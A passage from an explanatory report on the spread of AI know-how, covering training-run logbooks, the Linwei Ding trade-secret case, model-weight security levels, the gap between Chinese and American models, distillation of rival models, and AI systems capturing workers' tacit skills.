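where C is now the compute a developer has and A the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a follower has a fifth of the leader's compute and its methods are half as efficient. Its effective compute is then

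1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

of the leader's. Now it steals a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. This doubles its effective compute, and leaves it at a fifth of the leader's. Its methods are now as good as the leader's, so stealing more of them will not bring it any closer. It can only get past a fifth by acquiring more chips or by inventing something that the leader lacks.

The example probably overstates the thief's gain. Some methods save a larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones, so a follower with fewer chips may get less than the full doubling. Its advantage would also be temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace has continued, one stolen halving is worth about eight months of ordinary progress.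 A follower gains less if it would have found the method itself or read about it anyway.

### Keeping a training run alive

Other algorithmic secrets are practical know-how, like what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov about patience and grease. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published an unusual record of such know-how, a logbook of more than a hundred pages in which the engineers on duty wrote down what went wrong and what they tried.

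The final run used 992 chips. The team estimated that about a thousand chips would need 33 days if nothing failed, but the run took about two months. Faulty hardware forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and they replaced more than 100 machines. Other failures were unrelated to the hardware. During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which should fall steadily. In this run it sometimes shot up. The engineers would then go back to a copy of the model saved before the trouble began, lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments at each step), and restart from there.

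This usually worked, but they had no formula for how far to go back or how much to lower the rate. They once switched to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. The model's finished settings would fit on a page, but the logbook also records failures of the kind Collins wanted experimenters to publish.

Much of the skill of keeping a training run going has become software. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models with 16,384 chips. The run broke down unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, but engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, and programs handled the rest. As Cowan, David and Foray would expect, Meta codified the skill once breakdowns were frequent enough to make it worthwhile, and a thief can copy those programs.

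Noticing that something is wrong has been harder to automate. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described how it had trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips. The loss fell as it should, but after a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the total, the model was doing worse on tests than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team eventually found that the chips sharing the work on each layer had all started with the same random numbers, so parts of the model that should have started out different were identical. The team fixed the mistake and restarted the training from scratch.

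The engineers knew that the results were poor because they had trained the older model themselves. A newcomer working from stolen instructions would have seen a smooth loss curve and had nothing to compare it with. This fault would have been more dangerous to such a team than the obvious breakdowns in Meta's logbook because it was harder to notice. But Hugging Face used more than half as much compute for small experiments and debugging as for the final run, and a thief who has the final settings can skip most of that work, as Xtal skipped ASML's failed approaches.

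A thief who had the settings would still not know what to try next. A laboratory cannot afford to test every idea at full size, so its researchers try ideas on small models and judge which results will hold for a large one. Weapons designers described a similar skill in knowing which parts of a simulation to believe. Any competent team can use an idea if a document records that it worked, but a rival probably has to hire the researcher to get the judgement needed to pick that idea out of a hundred others.

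### Four terabytes from Mercor

Training data includes huge amounts of text from the internet, which any large developer can gather, and material that people produce specially, such as worked examples and ratings of a model's answers, which costs much more per page. Mercor, an American company that recruits specialists to write this material, supplies several of the leading developers. In the spring of 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Toner believes much of it can probably be used to train advanced models.

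After weights, training data like this is the easiest kind of secret to use. A developer that already trains models can add the examples to its own collection without knowing why the original customer ordered them. If the files include the customers' instructions to the specialists, the developer could also learn which weaknesses the leading companies were trying to correct. The data should stay useful until models stop making the mistakes it addresses. It is not publicly known whether any developer has trained on it.

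The theft also shows that a leading model's file is not too large to steal. Toner estimates that such a file is several terabytes, about as much as the hackers took from Mercor.

### Linwei Ding's notes

The best-documented theft of AI secrets mostly involved hardware. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its data centres. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into his own notes and uploaded them to a personal account. The Wire China puts the total at more than 14,000 pages. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, over 2,000 of these pages contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer.

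While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees. In November 2023, he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform on the scale of Google's. Someone tipped off Google about a month later. The FBI searched his house in January 2024, the day before his flight back to China.

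At Ding's trial, the prosecution and the defence disagreed about what the documents were worth. Prosecutors said the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to reproduce even parts of the system. Ding's lawyer compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

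Both sides had obvious reasons to say what they did, but the Chinese companies that considered hiring or funding Ding did not, and his messages recorded their opinions. One employer worried that Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had developed most of its infrastructure itself and integrated it closely. Much of what Ding knew was what Alfaro and her colleagues call organisational knowledge, and it worked only inside Google. In the spring of 2023 the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down a project he was presenting with a Chinese partner, because the pitch left out many technical points and explained the implementation in too little depth. By then Ding had uploaded hundreds of Google's documents. His pitch was still unconvincing, although he may have been afraid to show what the documents contained.

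The chairman of a Chinese start-up asked Ding to tell its staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding answered that "the documents related to it are subject to such requirements, but knowledge is not" once someone has left the job.

We do not know what a Chinese company could have done with the files, because there is no evidence that one ever had them. Ding downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned, but prosecutors did not show that he opened them after uploading them or sent them to anybody. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but not how much of the platform was based on Google's technology.

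The chip designs would have been of limited use in any case. Toner notes that a thief also needs access to a leading-edge factory, and nearly all belong to TSMC. SMIC could not make chips designed for TSMC's newest processes without extensive changes. The software for linking chips may have been more valuable, since Chinese developers have to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But Google had written much of it for its own hardware.

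In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to make money. The trade secret convictions stand, and in September Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison.

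The Justice Department is appealing against the judge's decision on espionage, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, although The Wire China's account of the trial says Ding signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus 7 percent of Zhisuan.

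### How well do AI companies guard their weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security based on the attackers each should stop. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers who try many targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable intelligence services, and level 5 should stop those services' top-priority operations.

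RAND found that the leading developers could take many steps immediately to protect model weights, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. It also concluded that defending against the strongest attackers would take much larger investments over several years.

Two years later, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, the middle of the scale, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 described in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two unnamed people. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies quoted in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with the government, and OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection.

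If the assessments are right, a capable government that badly wanted a leading model's weights could probably get them. No such theft has become public, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence service would have every reason to keep quiet.

Better security would also slow the companies' own work, because researchers need to use the weights every day and stricter controls on access and research data would hinder them, as secrecy did in East Germany's chip programme. A company might accept level 3 because it is more worried about competitors than about spies, even if its government would choose differently.

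The large size of model weights helps the defender. Sending four terabytes over a connection that carries a gigabit per second takes about nine hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 37 days, and its security staff have that long to notice. Such a limit does not protect algorithmic secrets, because a description of a new training method may be shorter than an ordinary email.

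## How did Chinese AI developers come so close to the American leaders?

No theft of a leading American model has become public, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

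Other measurements give longer lags. In the spring, tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, performed level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, and always by between four and 14 months.

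Part of the disagreement comes from how people count the months. As scaling01 describes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models months apart, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that scores 140 and another in July that scores 150, and a Chinese model released in September scores 145. The Chinese model is eight months behind the weaker American model and two behind the stronger, or about five if we draw a straight line between the two American scores. Raschka counts from the first closed model that did at least as well, which gives the shortest gap.

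The choice of tests matters at least as much. On a set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 97.1. But on an unpublished CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 percent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for a public test but not for one they have never seen. That is a reason to discount the gap of only 3 percent that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated from a public benchmark in October, reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

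A lag of three to eight months is very short compared with other technologies. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat the Moscow sapphire measurements, and SMIC's best chips resemble those TSMC was making six years ago. If tacit knowledge were a major barrier in AI, we would expect followers to take much longer. But a short lag does not mean the follower is about to overtake, because a company that copies every advance after six months can stay six months behind indefinitely. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

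### What anyone can read or download

Much of the knowledge Chinese developers needed was public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in late 2023, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, which Meta had described in detail.

Chinese developers now publish a great deal themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that sharing code and weights lets them work close to the frontier despite having few chips. People in Chinese laboratories told aiproem that DeepSeek does the expensive first stage of training and gives away the result, and that the other laboratories close the remaining gap with further training of their own (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). This account is secondhand, but it fits what the companies have published. For example,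 Moonshot's Kimi K2 used much of the design of DeepSeek-V3.

A follower can also learn a lot from the news that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and published little about the training. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later, by Raschka's count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar case in biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Both teams knew that it was worth persevering, as did the physicists who had heard that a helium–neon laser could work.

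### Where the researchers learned their trade

Taiwan and South Korea needed engineers who had worked for leading foreign companies to build their chip industries. DeepSeek seems to have needed few people with such experience. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company mainly hired recent graduates and PhD students from Chinese universities.

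This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI know-how spreads only through people who have worked at the leading companies. But the researchers may have learned from people in China as well as from papers. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, where many of China's AI researchers worked or interned, and Chinese universities have taught AI for decades. In Collins's terms, young researchers in Beijing or Hangzhou could acquire the field's collective knowledge without leaving the country.

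Some other companies do rely on people who trained abroad. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. But such returns are fairly rare. According to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI finds a smaller gap, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

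Staff also move between companies in the same country and take what they know with them. Luo Fuli, for example, worked on DeepSeek's models and now leads the AI model team at the phone maker Xiaomi. A few such moves can pass on most of a method, because the teams are small. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

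DeepSeek has also made original contributions, mostly ways of getting more out of fewer chips. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. As a model reads a text, it stores numbers about each token so that it can refer back to them. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 128 components that do this, known as attention heads, and in the ordinary design every head would keep two lists of 128 numbers, so each layer would store

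2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers for every token. With MLA, the layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers and recovers what each head needs from that. The same chip can therefore handle much longer texts or many more users.

A second method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes it cheaper to train a model by trial and error. Developers had usually trained a second model alongside the first, often about as large, to estimate how good an answer to expect. With GRPO, the model answers the same question many times, and the program compares the answers with each other. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ, its score is

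Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer is scored by how many standard deviations it is from the mean, so right answers score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek published this method, GRPO, in early 2024 and used it a year later to train R1.

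DeepSeek's engineers also had the practical skill of keeping a training run going. They trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with American export rules. They reported that the loss never shot up irrecoverably and that they never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. When Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B in 2022, both problems occurred repeatedly. DeepSeek had practised on smaller models, and its parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted them.

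None of this gives China a lasting advantage, because American companies can read the papers too. Epoch AI also points out that the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from companies with the most computing power. DeepSeek's published work has mainly made existing kinds of model cheaper.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In the original method, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student is trained on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible answer. If the teacher gives "sofa" a 60 percent chance and "couch" 35, the student learns that the two words are nearly interchangeable. Customers who use a model over the internet usually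 see only the word it produces, not the probabilities, so outsiders collect answers in bulk and train the student to imitate them.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a developer can also use a teacher model to remove errors from training data or to grade the student's attempts during trial-and-error training. Grading by a teacher is valuable for difficult work, such as converting a large piece of software, because it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student did it correctly.

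In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its models' reasoning, but did not name those responsible. OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a congressional committee. In September the FBI and two other American agencies also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, according to The Korea Times.

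Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Even a third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in R1's training, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek only about 150,000. At Lambert's estimated tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. If other companies do build on DeepSeek's models, the company that mattered most had the fewest of the exchanges Anthropic detected.

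### What a student can and cannot pick up

DeepSeek itself published one of the clearest tests of distillation, in which a small model improved far more by training on a stronger model's answers than by trial and error. Trial-and-error training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on a mathematics competition to 47 percent. Training the same model on R1's answers instead raised the score to 72.6 percent, close to R1's own 79.8.

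Broad knowledge is harder to pass on. In Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97. On graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, it scored 34 percent, not much better than guessing, while R1 scored 71.5.

A company that distils a rival's model, like one that steals it, gets some of the results of the rival's know-how but not the know-how itself. The company still needs a good model to start from and the equipment for large-scale trial-and-error training. It also has to wait until the rival's next model is available to distil, which may take a long time if access is restricted, as with Mythos.

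The accused companies have said little in detail. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in Nature in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in the training data contained some. That statement does not cover the later exchanges with Claude.

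Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for this in a joint test by the British and American governments. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far weaker at hacking than the latest American models, although it did well in general. A distilled model might have this weakness because American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But Moonshot may also have just worked less on hacking. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than overall in CAISI's tests.

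Toner thinks distillation provides at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly. CNAS emphasises that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble if it didn't help them, which is compatible with Toner's view. CNAS also acknowledges that measuring the effect properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

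### Would chips alone explain the gap?

Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American rivals. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times.

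We can estimate how long a lag this would cause if everyone had the same know-how. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. Combined with the eight-month halving from better methods, this makes the leaders' effective compute grow by a factor g of about 13 a year. A follower that uses the same methods with a tenth of the compute would then be behind by

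L = ln 10 / ln g ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. The measured lag is shorter, so on these figures Chinese companies do better than their chips would predict. To be only six months behind, they would have to use their compute nearly three times as efficiently as the leaders. Epoch AI's guess is that distillation can save several times the compute, which would be enough. The estimate is rough, because the growth rates may have changed and scores on public tests may flatter Chinese models. It does show that no tacit barrier is needed to explain why they are behind.

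Comparing models that took similar amounts of compute is a more direct test of know-how. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates for models released in the second half of 2025, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 66 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August | 4.9 | 139.6 |
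| Qwen3 (thinking version) | Alibaba | July | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3 came out less than two weeks apart and took almost the same compute, but Qwen3 scored nearly six points more. Epoch AI found that eight points corresponded to about four months of progress in early 2026, so Qwen3's lead amounts to about three months. OpenAI may not have used its best methods on gpt-oss-120b, since it was giving the model away. Even so, the comparison doesn't suggest that Alibaba lacked any skill that OpenAI had.

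### Newcomers with plenty of chips

xAI, an American newcomer with ample money and chips, reached the front in about two years. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, hired researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and within about a year was assembling a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored slightly higher than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model that spring. A month later GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. xAI had apparently used extra compute to make up for less efficient methods. It also had experienced people from the start, so its success does not show what a company with ample chips could achieve without them.

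Meta is a better example. It had been training large models for years and had more chips than almost anyone, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and others, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. By September 2026 it had a model that ranked above Kimi K3. Meta also bought many more chips in the meantime, so the new staff were not the only reason it improved, but a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain why it had fallen behind.

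Amazon, which owns some of the world's largest data centres, released an open model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, it was almost six months behind the best closed models, and so about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have wanted to give away its best work. But together with Meta's experience, Ergo's lag suggests that know-how matters in AI, and that the leading Chinese companies have more of it than some American companies with far better access to chips.

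Chips and know-how are also hard to separate, because researchers use chips to learn. Epoch AI finds that laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more for experiments than for their final training runs. They would not need to do this if they could learn everything they needed from papers and distillation. A laboratory with few chips can try fewer ideas, so its researchers get less practice in judging which ones will work at full scale. Some of the chip shortage also comes from a lack of know-how. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

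The clearest test would be to give a good Chinese laboratory as many chips as OpenAI has. If it caught up within a year or so, a shortage of chips had been the obstacle. If it stayed six months behind, it probably lacked something the leaders know but do not publish.

In late 2026 Chinese developers are losing access to both chips and the American models whose outputs they train on. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. Because the two changes came so close together, a longer lag would not by itself show which one caused it. DeepSeek's progress might help to separate them, since the company is moving to Huawei's chips and so depends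 less on rented foreign ones. If DeepSeek fell behind as fast as the others, the more likely cause would be the loss of access to American models, unless the Huawei chips had slowed it down.

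## Can AI make tacit knowledge copyable?

Distillation passes a skill from one model to another. A developer can also train a model on what skilled people do, and so copy skills that nobody has managed to describe. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the trouble such skills cause programmers. An ordinary program is a list of instructions, so programmers can automate a task only if somebody can say how to do it. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, for example, and for decades computers were bad at it.

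Machine learning avoids the paradox because it needs examples instead of rules. Engineers collect photographs labelled with names and adjust a model's weights until it gives the right names for photographs it was not trained on. Nobody states a rule or can read one in the weights afterwards, but the skill is now in a file that anyone can copy. Skilled people can work as usual without stopping to write anything down, as long as their work leaves a record and someone can tell the good examples from the bad. Autor noted that some researchers suspected such systems would be right on average but miss the exceptions that matter most.

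### What the best support staff knew

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied one of the first large workplaces to use a language model. The company sells business software to small American firms, and had thousands of people, most in the Philippines, answering customers' technical questions by text chat. From late 2020 it gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant suggested replies, which the staff could edit or ignore, and linked to the company's technical documents.

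The best people in this job have habits that are hard to put in a manual, such as knowing when to ask another question before proposing a solution. The firm that built the assistant did not try to describe these habits. It trained the model on past chats, labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. In simplified form, the training looks for the weights w that minimise

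Σ aᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a conversation so far, yᵢ is what the worker wrote next, f is the model's prediction, L measures how wrong it was, and aᵢ is larger for the best workers. Suppose the best tenth of the staff start with a question 80 percent of the time and everyone else does so 30 percent of the time. Then 35 percent of the examples start with a question, and the model will usually suggest a solution straight away. If the best workers' chats count ten times as much, the share rises to 56 percent and the model will usually suggest a question. The engineers don't need to know that asking questions is what makes these workers better.

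Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. Only two people trained staff to use the AI assistant, so members of the same team got it at different times. This let the economists compare workers with their own earlier records and with colleagues who were still waiting. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more, and workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. People still quote the figures from a 2023 version of the paper, which were 14 percent overall and 34 percent for novices.

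This is what we would expect if the model was passing on the best workers' habits. The weaker workers' messages also became more like those of their skilled colleagues, and when the software broke down, staff who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. The model, which is stored as a file, had apparently captured some of the experienced workers' skill and passed it on to novices who may never have met them.

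It is less clear how much of this was skill at solving problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the share of problems resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, so nearly all of the gain was in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Staff with an AI assistant worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker staff gained the most. The top fifth of staff got worse, with lower ratings and more returning customers, although they used the assistant less than others. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once.

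Customer support also suits machine learning unusually well because the whole job is typed, a chat takes about 40 minutes, and the company soon knows how it went. Three million chats is nearly 3,000 times the number of nuclear tests the United States has carried out, and those tests were all its weapons designers had to learn from.

A stolen copy of the assistant would soon be out of date. Managers at the software company still met each worker weekly to pass on news, such as the fix for a new bug, that a model trained on last year's chats would lack. The company can retrain its model on new chats, which a thief would not have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best workers followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, so even the company may run short of good examples to train on.

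### Turning experience into files

In his April testimony, Lohn argued that AI is making it easier to steal know-how from companies, even those that train no models of their own. He gave the example of EUV lithography machines. Keeping one running when something goes wrong takes decades of experience, which teams of engineers carry in their heads. But companies are now reorganising their work so that AI agents can do part of it, which requires putting that experience into a form a computer can read. A hacker can then copy it along with the blueprints.

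Lohn gives no figures or cases, but programmers can already see this happening. A coding agent starts each job with only its training and the files it can open. It can't learn from colleagues over lunch, as a new employee would, so programmers keep a file of instructions for it beside the code, explaining, for example, which tests to run first or which old module to leave alone. This is relational tacit knowledge, and agents make it worth writing down. When a programmer corrects an agent, a log usually records the correction too.

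AI companies have gone furthest in making tacit knowledge copyable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research staff, reports that several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them, because researchers now ask an agent. Questions in one of the main internal help channels have also declined. The laser builders whom Collins studied had to telephone another laboratory for this kind of help. At OpenAI, much of the knowledge they would have called for must now be in the model or in files that the agents can read.

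About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company monitors their actions and reviews transcripts of their work. Stored transcripts would show which experiments failed and how people recovered, details that published papers usually omit. They would probably be worth more to a rival than the staff discussions a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023.

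The evidence from chip companies is thinner, consisting of proposals, advertising and plans. Huang (2026), a Taiwanese engineering professor, complains in a talk abstract, *AI Powered LLM for Semiconductor Knowledge Sharing*, that manuals are so hard to use that new employees keep having to ask senior engineers, and proposes a language model as the remedy. Siemens, which sells software to chip companies, advertises agents as containing the know-how of expert engineers. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that SK hynix will install 250 servers with 2,000 Nvidia processors at one of its Korean plants, partly to run internal agents. The known thefts from chipmakers still involve photographs, handwritten notes and recruited employees.

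However, chipmakers have a strong reason to write more down. According to a conference description from the trade association SEMI, general coding agents do poorly in chip plants because each company's ways of handling its data rarely appear in the public text that models learn from. A chipmaker that wants useful agents therefore has to supply that knowledge itself.

AI also makes stolen documents easier to use. The translator for Japan's first cotton mill needed a year to translate one book. A model can translate thousands of pages in an afternoon, find the few that matter and explain the unfamiliar terms. Thieves used to have nobody to ask about stolen papers, but a model can now answer at least the questions that any specialist in the field could. It can't supply details that the papers leave out and only the original company knows.

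### Work that leaves no record

Machine learning can capture only what has been recorded. If Collins's laser builders had tried to keep a complete log for an AI agent, they would have left out the length of the capacitor lead because they did not know it mattered. Factory sensors may pick up details that people overlook, but a model trained on one plant's sensor data mostly learns the quirks of that plant's machines.

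Manual skill is harder to record than conversation. Robotics companies record people guiding robot arms through jobs such as folding laundry, and train models on the recordings. The films from the workbenches in Shenzhen could in principle be used to train models for assembly work, but only Zeiss could record its own mirror polishing.

A model might instead coach a beginner who does the work by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested this by having 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory biology tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models. Between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed the main series. The people with models did a little better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results may no longer hold.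 However, beginners will still often fail to notice the mistakes they need to ask about.

Organisational knowledge, such as a team's routines, may show up in messages and agent logs, but no single company has a record of everything that goes into an EUV machine. A thief would have to break into ASML, Zeiss, TRUMPF and probably many smaller suppliers, and would still lack the suppliers' factories.

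### Research skill in the weights

AI research has few of these limits because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. Captured B-29s could do none of the design work on the next Soviet bomber, but if models can do part of this research, someone who steals a model's weights also steals some skill in making the next model.

In November OpenAI published a second report on its research staff. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the rates below, for technical questions and for building environments, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report.

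| Task | Completed without human help (percent) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 |
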